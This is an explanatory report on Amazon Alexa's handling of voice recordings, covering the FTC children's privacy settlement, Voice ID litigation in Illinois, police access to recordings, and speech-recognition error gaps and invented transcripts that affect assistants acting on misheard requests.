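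Amazon also kept location data from the Alexa phone app after customers had deleted it. It discovered the fault in February 2018 and marked it as corrected that October, but found in April 2019 that it was still there. It kept finding more deletion errors until early 2022. This looks more like poor engineering than a deliberate practice, unlike the keeping of transcripts, but customers couldn't detect either.

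### What the settlement requires

Amazon settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations. It paid a $25 million penalty under the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), which Judge Tana Lin signed on 19 July 2023. According to the complaint, Amazon's annual revenue was more than $380 billion, or roughly $25 million every 35 minutes.

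Any lasting effect comes from the other terms. Amazon must find child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete the child's personal information within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again. Amazon must not mislead customers about what it deletes. A vice president responsible for Alexa must certify compliance every year for ten years.

The order also requires Amazon to honour deletion requests, but its definitions leave several things out:

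| What Amazon holds | Must Amazon delete it on request? |
|---|---|
| Audio linked to a customer | Yes |
| Full transcript linked to a customer | Yes |
| Transcript that Amazon can't reasonably link to anyone | No |
| Voice message the customer sent to somebody else | No |
| Model trained on the recording before its deletion | No |
| Conclusions drawn from the recording before its deletion | No |

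The FTC announced that the order would bar Amazon from using such data to train its algorithms, but this applies only to training after the data is deleted. If Amazon trained a speech recogniser on a child's recordings in 2018 and the parents had them deleted in 2024, Amazon can keep using the recogniser. The FTC had been stricter with other companies. In 2022 it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy any algorithms built with data the company had collected illegally from children. Amazon trained Alexa's recogniser on far more speech than these children's, and one child's contribution is hard to remove from a trained network, so the same remedy might have meant retraining much of Alexa.

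The order also allows indefinite retention. A child who speaks to Alexa once a year never has an inactive profile, so Amazon can keep everything that child says until a parent intervenes. The order sets no time limit for adults' recordings. The government argued in its complaint that Amazon needed a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request, but it settled for much weaker limits than that argument implied.

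### Amazon's case for keeping recordings

According to the complaint, Amazon said it kept children's recordings to respond to their commands, let parents review the recordings, and improve speech recognition. Responding to commands can't justify years of storage. Being able to review recordings does benefit some parents, as well as adults who want to find out what activated their speaker.

Improving recognition is the best of the three reasons. Children pronounce words differently from adults, so a recogniser trained mostly on adults will understand them badly. Even the government called the recordings a "valuable data bank" for training Alexa. A six-year-old's recording is still useful when that child turns ten, because other six-year-olds will be using the speaker. But Amazon could have trained Alexa on recordings from families who agreed to it, without keeping each child's name attached.

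Amazon also says that parents can decide how long it keeps recordings, or have it keep none. It says it required verifiable parental consent before a child could use the service and discussed its approach with the FTC before the launch. These were real protections, and many children's apps had fewer. Courthouse News reported that about 85% of the more than 2,000 Alexa skills aimed at children had no posted privacy policy. Still, parents who pressed "delete" had withdrawn their consent for those recordings, so their consent at sign-up doesn't justify keeping the transcripts.

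### The end of on-device processing

From 2021, some Echo owners could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", according to SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device*. The speaker then processed the sound itself instead of sending Amazon a recording that it could keep.

Amazon withdrew the setting on 28 March 2025. It had emailed the affected customers about two weeks earlier (Jackson, 2025, *Do You Hear What I Hear?*) but made no general announcement. According to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, the company said it was concentrating on privacy controls that work with generative AI, which relies on "the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". Amazon was about to release Alexa+, a generative AI version of the assistant.

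Amazon also said that fewer than 0.03% of customers used the setting, UNB reported. That figure is a poor measure of how many would have wanted it, because only three Echo models offered it, only Americans who had set the device to English could use it, and customers had to know that it existed.

The technical reason is partly convincing. A language model like the one behind Alexa+ is far too large to run on a speaker. But the speaker could still turn speech into text and send only the text, unless the new model needs the sound itself, as some do. Keeping that option would have meant maintaining a second system on old hardware for very few people. That is a reasonable business reason to drop it, but it is separate from the one about computing power.

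Amazon moved the affected customers to the "Don't save recordings" setting. Their audio now goes to Amazon's servers, and the company promises not to keep it. Other customers can delete recordings by hand or have them deleted after a set period. Choosing not to save recordings turns off features that depend on recognising who is speaking, according to The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025). A household that wants Alexa to tell the parents' calendars apart therefore has to let Amazon keep some recordings.

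The practical difference between the two settings may be small for most people. But outside researchers can tell whether a speaker sends audio by watching its network traffic, while nobody outside Amazon can check what the company deletes. Amazon kept transcripts until 2019, and customers didn't notice because they had no way to check.

### Do requests change the ads people see?

Iqbal and colleagues also tested whether Alexa requests influence advertising. They set up ten Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account, browser profile and internet address. Nine accounts each represented a person with a single interest, such as fashion, pets or religion. For each, the researchers installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in that category and used a synthetic voice to speak the skills' listed sample commands. For the tenth account, a control, they installed no skills and said nothing to Alexa.

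Browsers logged in to these accounts then visited 200 websites that auction advertising space in a way that reveals the bids. Advertisers usually bid more to reach a person they know something about, so higher bids suggest they have learned something about that person.

Installing the skills did not discernibly change the bids, but after the synthetic voice had used them, all nine accounts drew higher bids than the control. The table gives bids per thousand ad views for five of the nine.

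| Account | Median bid | Mean bid | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets & Animals | 0.156 | 0.223 | Yes |
| Religion & Spirituality | 0.120 | 0.323 | Yes |
| Fashion & Style | 0.090 | 0.403 | Yes |
| Smart Home | 0.071 | 0.218 | No |
| Health & Fitness | 0.057 | 0.310 | No |
| Control | 0.030 | 0.153 | |

Six of the nine differences were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Median bids were about two to five times the control's. The study's summary reports bids up to 30 times higher, but that is the ratio of the highest bids for the Health & Fitness account to the control's average. Health & Fitness was one of the three accounts whose bids did not differ significantly from the control's overall.

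The experiment's control is weak because it never spoke to Alexa. Advertisers may have learned that the Pets & Animals account was interested in pets, or only that it belonged to an active Alexa customer. A second control that asked only about the weather would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Amazon's own files are better evidence. The researchers asked the company for its data on each account and received lists of advertising interests for three of the nine. Amazon had inferred that the fashion account was interested in fashion, beauty products and video entertainment. Other inferences were odd, such as an interest in pet supplies for the Smart Home account, which had no pet skills. Accurate or not, these inferences show that Amazon was using Alexa activity to build advertising profiles.

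The ads themselves are much weaker evidence. Researchers checked 255 Amazon ads by hand and found ten that appeared in only one account and matched its skills. Seven of these were for a dehumidifier, shown to an account with an air-quality skill. But 26 ads for Kindles and Wi-Fi routers appeared only in the religion account, with no obvious connection to religion, so an ad that appears in only one account is not necessarily targeted.

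Amazon said in 2022 that many of the study's conclusions rested on inaccurate inferences or speculation, and that it did not sell customers' personal information or share Alexa requests with advertising networks. It acknowledged that a song or purchase requested through Alexa could affect the ads it showed, just as a purchase on its website could. Both sides therefore agree that requests can influence Amazon's own advertising, but disagree about whether the information reaches anyone else.

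The study has only indirect evidence on whether Amazon told outside companies what people said to Alexa. It found 41 companies that matched their identifiers for a web user with Amazon's, a practice called cookie syncing, and these companies bid more than others. Matching identifiers lets two companies recognise the same person, but it doesn't prove that Amazon shared what that person said.

The synthetic voice gave Alexa commands and Amazon used its record of them, so these findings do not support the suspicion that speakers secretly listen to conversations for advertisers. According to Iqbal and colleagues, Amazon's policies did not clearly mention this use of the commands until after the researchers had made their findings public.

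### How Alexa recognises a voice

Besides speech recognition, which works out what somebody said, Alexa has offered speaker recognition since October 2017. This feature, called Voice ID, works out who is speaking so that Alexa can, for example, play that person's music or read out their messages. It relies on a voiceprint, a numerical description of a voice that can identify the speaker.

To enrol, a user opens the Alexa app and reads a few phrases aloud. Two of the people now suing Amazon read four each and another read ten, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The public version of the opinion blacks out what Amazon does with the recordings, but most modern speaker-recognition systems work in much the same way. A neural network converts each phrase into a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers train it on many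 speakers so that the lists are similar when the same person is speaking, whatever the words, and dissimilar otherwise. The system then averages the lists from enrolment to make the voiceprint.

When someone speaks later, the system converts that speech into a new list *b* and compares it with the stored voiceprint *a*, typically by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If each list had only two numbers, a voiceprint of (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 against a new phrase of (0.6, 0.8) and 0 against a phrase of (−0.6, 0.8). With a threshold of 0.7, the system would accept the first speaker and reject the second. A lower threshold would recognise an owner with a cold more often, but would also mistake more guests for the owner.

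A voiceprint works only with the network that made it. If Amazon improves the network, it has to recalculate every voiceprint, presumably from stored recordings. The Illinois opinion mentions a "World Rebuild" that affected all enrolled users at once, which may have been such an update.

### The Illinois class action

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers voiceprints, as well as fingerprints and face scans. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and how long it will keep the voiceprint, and it must get a written release. The company must also publish a policy for destroying voiceprints, and it may not sell them. People can sue without showing financial loss, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. Most states provide no comparable right to sue.

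On the Voice ID enrolment screen, Amazon asks users to "authorize the creation, use, improvement, and storage of your voice ID". The people suing say this isn't enough, because no screen mentions a voiceprint or biometric data.

Amazon answers that Voice ID does not create voiceprints as the law defines them, and that users consented anyway. It commissioned a survey in which about 87% of participants, after seeing its disclosures, believed that it collected a biometric voiceprint. This is in tension with the first defence, because it would mean that most people believed something Amazon says is untrue. But a defendant may argue both, and the survey does suggest that the word missing from the disclosures misled few people. The plaintiffs reply that the legal test is what the company disclosed, not what individual customers guessed.

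Loevy's *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026), from another Illinois lawsuit over Amazon's voice processing, offers evidence against the first defence. It says Amazon uses the word "voiceprint" in its documentation for two business products that identify callers, and that it requires customers of some of its cloud services to comply with the Illinois law. This suggests that Amazon knew the law well, but it doesn't settle whether Alexa's Voice ID works the same way as those products.

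Judge Franklin Valderrama certified a class in November 2025 without deciding either question. He found only that one trial could resolve both for everyone, because all the users had seen the same screens. The class consists of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon has created a voiceprint since 27 June 2014. About 1.18 million people with Illinois billing addresses had enrolled by June 2023. Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, called the decision a major ruling.

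At $1,000 each, those 1.18 million people would be owed $1.18 billion. The plaintiffs count at least two violations per person, which would double the sum. But Illinois changed the law in 2024 to allow one recovery per person for repeated collection, and courts have disagreed about whether the change covers older cases. A judge can also award less than the maximum. Any settlement would probably be much smaller.

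The case had not settled by 7 October 2026, according to Levine's *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (2025, since updated). A first mediation ended without an agreement in February, and in March the federal appeals court in Chicago refused to hear Amazon's appeal against the certification. The two sides scheduled a second mediation for 29 October and had to report to the judge by 5 November.

A separate class action in Seattle is about recordings rather than voiceprints. In July 2025 Judge Robert Lasnik allowed people who had registered Alexa devices to sue as a nationwide class under Washington State's consumer protection law. They say Amazon did not properly disclose that it kept their recordings and might use them commercially. Amazon denies the claim.

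### Guests and children who never agreed

When a babysitter asks an Echo for the time, the recording goes into the account of the owner, who accepted Amazon's terms during setup. The babysitter has not accepted them and, unlike the owner, cannot play or delete the recording. A visiting child is in the same position, and COPPA may not help much, because the 2023 order's rules on inactive profiles apply only where Amazon actually knows that the user is a child.

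Children can sometimes sue in court over Alexa recordings even if their parents agreed to arbitration. In 2021 a federal appeals court refused to send a group of children's claims to private arbitration because the children themselves had not accepted the arbitration clause in Amazon's terms.

To tell that a guest isn't an enrolled user, Voice ID has to analyse the guest's voice and compare it with the stored voiceprints. It might discard the result within a second, and a company could reasonably say that it never identified anyone. But if that analysis counts as collecting a voiceprint, Illinois law requires written consent from every visitor who speaks, which a smart speaker couldn't realistically obtain.

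A California judge faced a related issue in an Illinois woman's lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook. According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, the judge let the case continue because the two sides still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her. Guests have a better claim if a company only has to be able to identify them than if it must actually have matched a voice to a name.

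### Recordings as evidence

Amazon can also use stored recordings to challenge a user's testimony. Jason Stebbins, one of the Illinois plaintiffs, testified that he would never have asked to teach Alexa his voice. Amazon's lawyers then played a recording in which he said, "Alexa I want to teach you my voice." The plaintiffs argued that he had only followed Alexa's prompts. Judge Valderrama accepted that Stebbins might have a credibility problem, but let him represent the class because he did not find the problem likely to harm the other members.

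Police have also sought recordings in murder investigations. In Bentonville, Arkansas, detectives investigating a man's death in a hot tub in 2015 obtained a warrant for recordings from the Echo of the homeowner, James Bates. Amazon resisted, arguing that the First Amendment protects both a customer's requests and Alexa's answers, so police should have to show a special need for the recordings. Bates agreed to release them before the judge ruled, and prosecutors later dropped the murder charge against him. In 2018 a New Hampshire judge ordered Amazon to hand over any recordings from a two-day period around a double murder.

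Amazon's published policy requires a search warrant for the content of recordings, though a subpoena, which is easier to get, can be enough for basic account details. This gives Alexa users more protection than most American drivers have, since police can usually search stored plate records without a warrant.

Alexa recordings will seldom capture a crime, because the device saves sound only after the wake word or a false activation. The time of a recording may be more useful than the words in it. A request to turn off the lights at 2 a.m. suggests that someone was at home and awake, and Voice ID might indicate who, which could support or undermine an alibi.

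A warrant for an account can also expose recordings of everyone who has spoken to the device, including guests who were never suspects and don't know they were recorded. Customers who set Amazon to save no recordings leave much less for police to find. Once customers know of an investigation, it is too late to change the setting, because deleting recordings then could be a crime.

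## Speech recognition errors and who bears them

Amazon's best argument for keeping children's recordings was that recognisers trained mostly on adults perform poorly on children's speech. They also perform poorly for other people whose speech is rare in the training data, such as those with an unfamiliar dialect or a speech impairment. These people have to repeat themselves more often, and their assistants are more likely to do something they didn't ask for.

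### From sound to words

A speech recogniser first cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long, and measures the energy in each slice at different pitches. A neural network called the encoder turns these measurements into lists of numbers that describe the sounds. In most current systems, a decoder then produces the text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next piece is, given the sound and the text so far. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these steps:

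P(w₁ … wₙ | audio) = P(w₁ | audio) × P(w₂ | w₁, audio) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, audio)

Like the plate recogniser TRBA, the decoder uses its earlier output to fill in what is unclear, such as a last word drowned out by a slamming door. But it can also replace an unusual word with a common one.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs that differ in how they learn which words go together. The oldest converts sound directly into letters and has no language model. Whisper, an openly available recogniser from OpenAI, learned word patterns from the transcripts of 680,000 hours of recordings. The newest systems pass the output of an audio encoder to a large language model already trained on text.

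Rare speech causes trouble for all speech recognizers because they are trained to reduce their average error. If one recording in 100 has a certain accent, getting every word of those recordings wrong adds only about one percentage point to the average, so training does little to correct these errors. For example, many speakers of African American English drop the last consonant of "cold", and a network trained on few such speakers may transcribe the word as "coal".

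### Black and white speakers in 2020

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) compared how accurately services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft transcribed Black and white speakers. They used recorded interviews with 73 Black speakers in North Carolina, Washington, DC, and upstate New York, and 42 white speakers in California. They matched passages of 5 to 50 seconds from the two groups by the speaker's age and gender and the passage's length, which left 2,141 passages from each group, 19.8 hours in all.

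The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Black men had the highest average, 41%. Microsoft's service did best, at 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's did worst, at 45% and 23%. The services got more than half the words wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' passages, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Recognisers of that time generally still had separate acoustic models for sounds and language models for vocabulary and grammar. To find out which was at fault, the researchers first checked the vocabulary and found that the services' known words covered 98–99% of what both groups said. They could not examine the companies' language models, so they used public ones such as GPT-2, for which the Black speakers' passages were slightly easier to predict.

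The researchers then compared 206 pairs of short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Since the words were identical, vocabulary and grammar could not explain any difference in error rates.

| Service | Error rate, Black speakers | Error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
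| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

The average error rate was still about twice as high for Black speakers, which suggests that the problem lies in the acoustic models, probably because too few Black speakers were in the training recordings.

The comparison's main weakness is that the two groups lived in different parts of the country. But region alone probably doesn't explain the gap in error rates, because errors rose with the number of dialect features in a passage. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used the fewest of these features, and their median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. Those in Princeville, North Carolina, used the most, and their median was 38%.

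Grammatical differences can still cause recognition errors. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports that leaving out a form of "be", as in "he a pastor", raised the error rate of all five recognisers tested. Simplifying consonants at the ends of words had a small effect, which was reliable for only three of the five. These findings are compatible with the earlier result, because pronunciation features were about seven times as common as grammatical ones in the passages that Koenecke and colleagues analysed for dialect. Grammar could therefore cause errors wherever it differed and still explain little of the overall gap.

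### Which gaps have narrowed

Ginjala and colleagues tested nine openly available recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine. The size of the gap varied, however:

| Recogniser | Error rate, Black speakers | Error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.3% | 9.4% |
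| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Whisper's error rates for Black and white speakers are almost equal, while Qwen3 makes three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white ones. Qwen3 still makes fewer errors for Black speakers than Whisper does. A company that reported only the ratio between groups could therefore look fair while serving everyone badly. All these rates are far below the 35% reported in 2020, but comparing them directly would exaggerate the progress, because prompts read aloud are easier to transcribe than conversation.

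The tests did not show that adding a large language model to a recogniser makes the gaps worse, though this might be expected because such models learn mostly from standard written English. Among the more accurate systems, a recogniser with a large language model had the smallest ratio between the worst- and best-served ethnic groups, at 2.3. Whisper's three versions had ratios of 3.1 to 4.0.

The best result across accents is encouraging, with Qwen3's error rates ranging from 4.4% to 8.0% for six accents of English. On Indian-accented speech, Whisper's word error rate was 13.2% for the medium version but 19.0% for the larger large-v3, and half of large-v3's errors were extra words that the speaker had not said. Good results in quiet recordings may also not hold in a noisy kitchen. With moderate background noise, Qwen3's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian-accented speakers but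 did not rise for Canadians.

Children speak at a higher pitch than adults, with less regular rhythm and grammar, and older people's voices can be breathy, hoarse or shaky. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used systems on speech from both groups, and on accents, echo, telephone sound and other difficult conditions. Accuracy fell sharply but unevenly, and a system's accuracy in one language or condition did not predict its accuracy in another. Echo alone raised the average error rate for English conversation from 19.9% to 31.9%, a problem for anyone speaking from across a tiled room.

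The evidence on speech impairments is strongest for aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared six commercial services on interviews with 321 people who had aphasia and 216 who did not. Every service's error rate was higher for people with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points. The average error rate was about 7% for the comparison group, 12% for the mildest type of aphasia and 31% for the most severe. The transcripts date from October 2023, so current services may do better. In the same data, the error rate was about five percentage points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, after adjusting for aphasia, age, education and sound quality.

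These figures also depend on what counts as a correct transcript. If someone says "h- he he wanted to", a recogniser can keep the stumbles or remove them. All six people with aphasia who answered the researchers' question about this preferred the cleaned-up version. Whisper did better than Amazon's service when the researchers left most stumbles in, but worse when they took them out.

Many people with aphasia also have trouble typing, so they have fewer alternatives when a voice assistant fails. Repeated failures also affect users emotionally. In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found that recognition errors left African American users feeling othered.

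### Text that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers sometimes produce whole sentences that are not in the recording. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) describe running 13,140 recordings through Whisper in spring 2023. Each was about one sentence long, and about 40% came from people with aphasia. Invented text usually differs from one run to the next, so the researchers processed every recording twice and checked the differences by hand. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl.

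Researchers confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. That is a minimum, since the method misses any invented text that was the same in both transcriptions of a recording. In 38% of the affected transcripts, the additions were potentially harmful. Some described violence, and others included made-up names, family relationships or illnesses.

The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the comparison group. Pauses probably explain much of the difference. On average, 41% of a recording from someone with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% in the comparison group. During a pause, the sound gives the decoder almost no information. Each step in the formula above then depends mainly on the earlier words, so the decoder continues the text with something plausible.

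OpenAI's updates appear to have helped, as by December 2023 Whisper's transcripts of only 12 of the 187 recordings still contained invented text. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies produced none on the same recordings, but that comparison favoured them because the researchers had selected recordings on which Whisper failed. Mei and colleagues provide better evidence. They looked for invented text in all six services' transcripts and found it only in Whisper's, confirming 56 cases, 53 of them from people with aphasia. They also cite press reports that a medical tool built on Whisper had transcribed more than seven million doctor's visits. An invented illness or drug in such a transcript could mislead the next doctor.

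Other recognisers besides Whisper also invent text. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had people check the output of seven recognisers, including three from Nvidia, on 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls. Each recogniser invented text in between 21% and 44% of the clips. The researchers had picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, so these rates are much higher than a typical user would see. The lowest rate was for a modified Whisper that, according to *CrisperWhisper* (2024), had produced no harmful inventions on the aphasia recordings.

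Speech recognition systems often invent text when a recording contains no speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40% of such recordings. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found words in 62% of Whisper's transcripts of near-silence and 97% of its transcripts of music. The rates vary partly with the type of sound and partly with whether a lone full stop is counted as text.

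Developers can train a recogniser to output nothing when nobody is speaking, but it may then miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on recordings without speech, produced words for only 17% of the near-silent clips. In another test, it recovered only 41% of the phrases that someone had actually spoken, compared with 70% for large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by adding recordings in which a synthetic voice says phrases that recognisers often invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best version produced words for 2.4% of the near-silent clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. It still produced words for almost half of a larger set of real recordings without speech.

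### From a misheard number to a purchase

Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's shopping assistant, can buy a product automatically once the price meets a condition the customer has set, as Sizov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Suppose a video game costs $60 and someone says, "Buy the game if it drops to fifteen dollars." The recogniser outputs "fifty" instead of "fifteen". Only one word in nine is wrong, and the sentence still makes sense. Two weeks later the price falls to $48, and the assistant buys the game, which the customer wanted only at $15. The customer isn't talking to the assistant at that moment and so has no chance to notice the error.

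Messages and calls can go wrong in the same way, such as when the recogniser drops the "not" from "Tell Sam I'm not coming" or outputs "Dan" instead of "Dana". Tay and colleagues warn that a recogniser may complete a sentence with words nobody said if the recording cuts off early, and that an assistant has to distinguish "delete" from "delete all".

A language model behind the recogniser can repair some of these errors by considering what people usually ask for. In the example, suppose that nine in ten customers who name one of the two prices for a $60 game choose $50. The speaker's voice is indistinct, and the sound fits "fifteen" only 1.5 times as well as "fifty". Multiplying how common each request is by how well it fits the sound gives:

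fifty: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

fifteen: 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15

The system therefore gives "fifty" a probability of 0.9 / 1.05, or 86%. The language model has corrected the recogniser if the customer said "fifty", but if the customer said "fifteen", it has replaced the right word with the wrong one and given the wrong one a high probability.

The result would be different for someone whose speech the recogniser handles well. If the sound fitted "fifteen" 20 times as well, "fifteen" would score 2 against 0.9 and win with 69% of the total. Context therefore tends to help people who make common requests. People who make unusual requests need the recogniser to distinguish their words clearly, which it does less often for some groups than for others.

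If a voice assistant's recogniser passes only the word "fifty" to the language model, the information that "fifteen" fit nearly as well is lost. Developers can avoid this by passing on several possible transcripts with their scores, or by using a model that processes the sound directly. The assistant could then ask which price the customer meant.

### Assistants that can do more

Alexa+, the rebuilt Siri and Google's new smart-speaker assistant, Gemini for Home, all use large language models. Amazon, Apple and Google do not regularly publish how often these assistants carry out the wrong action. Trock (2026), in *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered*, links some odd behaviour to recent changes in Alexa's software, but a list of anecdotes can't show how common such behaviour is. The tests described above measure wrong words rather than wrong actions, and the recognisers they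 cover may differ from the ones in these products.

The range of possible wrong actions is growing. *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* (Sood, 2026) reports that Amazon expanded Alexa for Shopping to more than 100 tasks in October 2026, including managing subscriptions and changing delivery instructions. Customers use these features in Amazon's app or on its website, where they can type, so many requests bypass speech recognition. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that the assistant had more than 400 million users in a year.

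Other companies now offer personal agents that can buy things and send email through accounts the user has connected. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, whose company competes with outside shopping agents, called them "still not great, nor more convenient". An agent may also take several steps from one instruction. If speech recognition gets the date of a trip wrong, the agent could book a hotel, email the hosts and move a meeting before the user sees any of it.

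### What confirmation prevents and costs

The simplest protection is for the assistant to repeat the important details before it acts: "I'll buy the game if it drops to fifty dollars. Is that right?" The customer can then correct the price. A vaguer question, such as "Shall I set that up?", would not reveal the mistake.

If a confirmation takes four seconds, a household that makes 30 requests a day would spend two minutes confirming them all. People would probably stop listening and say yes out of habit, much as police officers come to trust plate-reader alerts. If two of those requests spend money or contact someone, confirming only those would take eight seconds. Requests to play a song or turn on a light hardly need confirmation, because the user notices a mistake at once and can easily undo it.

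An assistant could instead ask only when its confidence is low, which would be more convenient but would miss errors made with high confidence. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant in the example would set the $50 limit without asking. For email, a short delay with a chance to cancel takes less time than a question, but it helps only if the user is looking at the screen.

Spoken confirmation can fail. In 2018 an Echo in Portland, Oregon, sent a recording of a family's private conversation to one of their contacts. Amazon said the device had activated by mistake and misinterpreted part of the conversation as a request to send a message. The company said it had then asked aloud for a recipient and for confirmation, and had mistaken more background talk for the answers. The family said they had not heard it ask.

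A similar risk arises when recognisers invent words that nobody said. Barański and colleagues found that "yes", "yeah" and "okay" were among the words most often invented by the recognisers they tested, so an assistant with the same fault could treat a noisy pause as agreement. Recognisers can also assign words to the wrong speaker. *Decoding disparities*, a test on conversations between nurses and patients, found that this was the main reason Amazon's general service had an error rate of 86% on utterances of under five words.

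Tapping on a phone avoids these problems but is not hands-free. Alexa offers a spoken purchase code, which can stop a child or a television from ordering something but does not correct a misheard price.

Confirming purchases also takes more effort for people whose speech the assistant recognises least accurately. If it gets 95% of someone's requests right, they have to correct about one purchase in 20. At 80%, they have to correct about four in 20, and the assistant may get those corrections wrong too.
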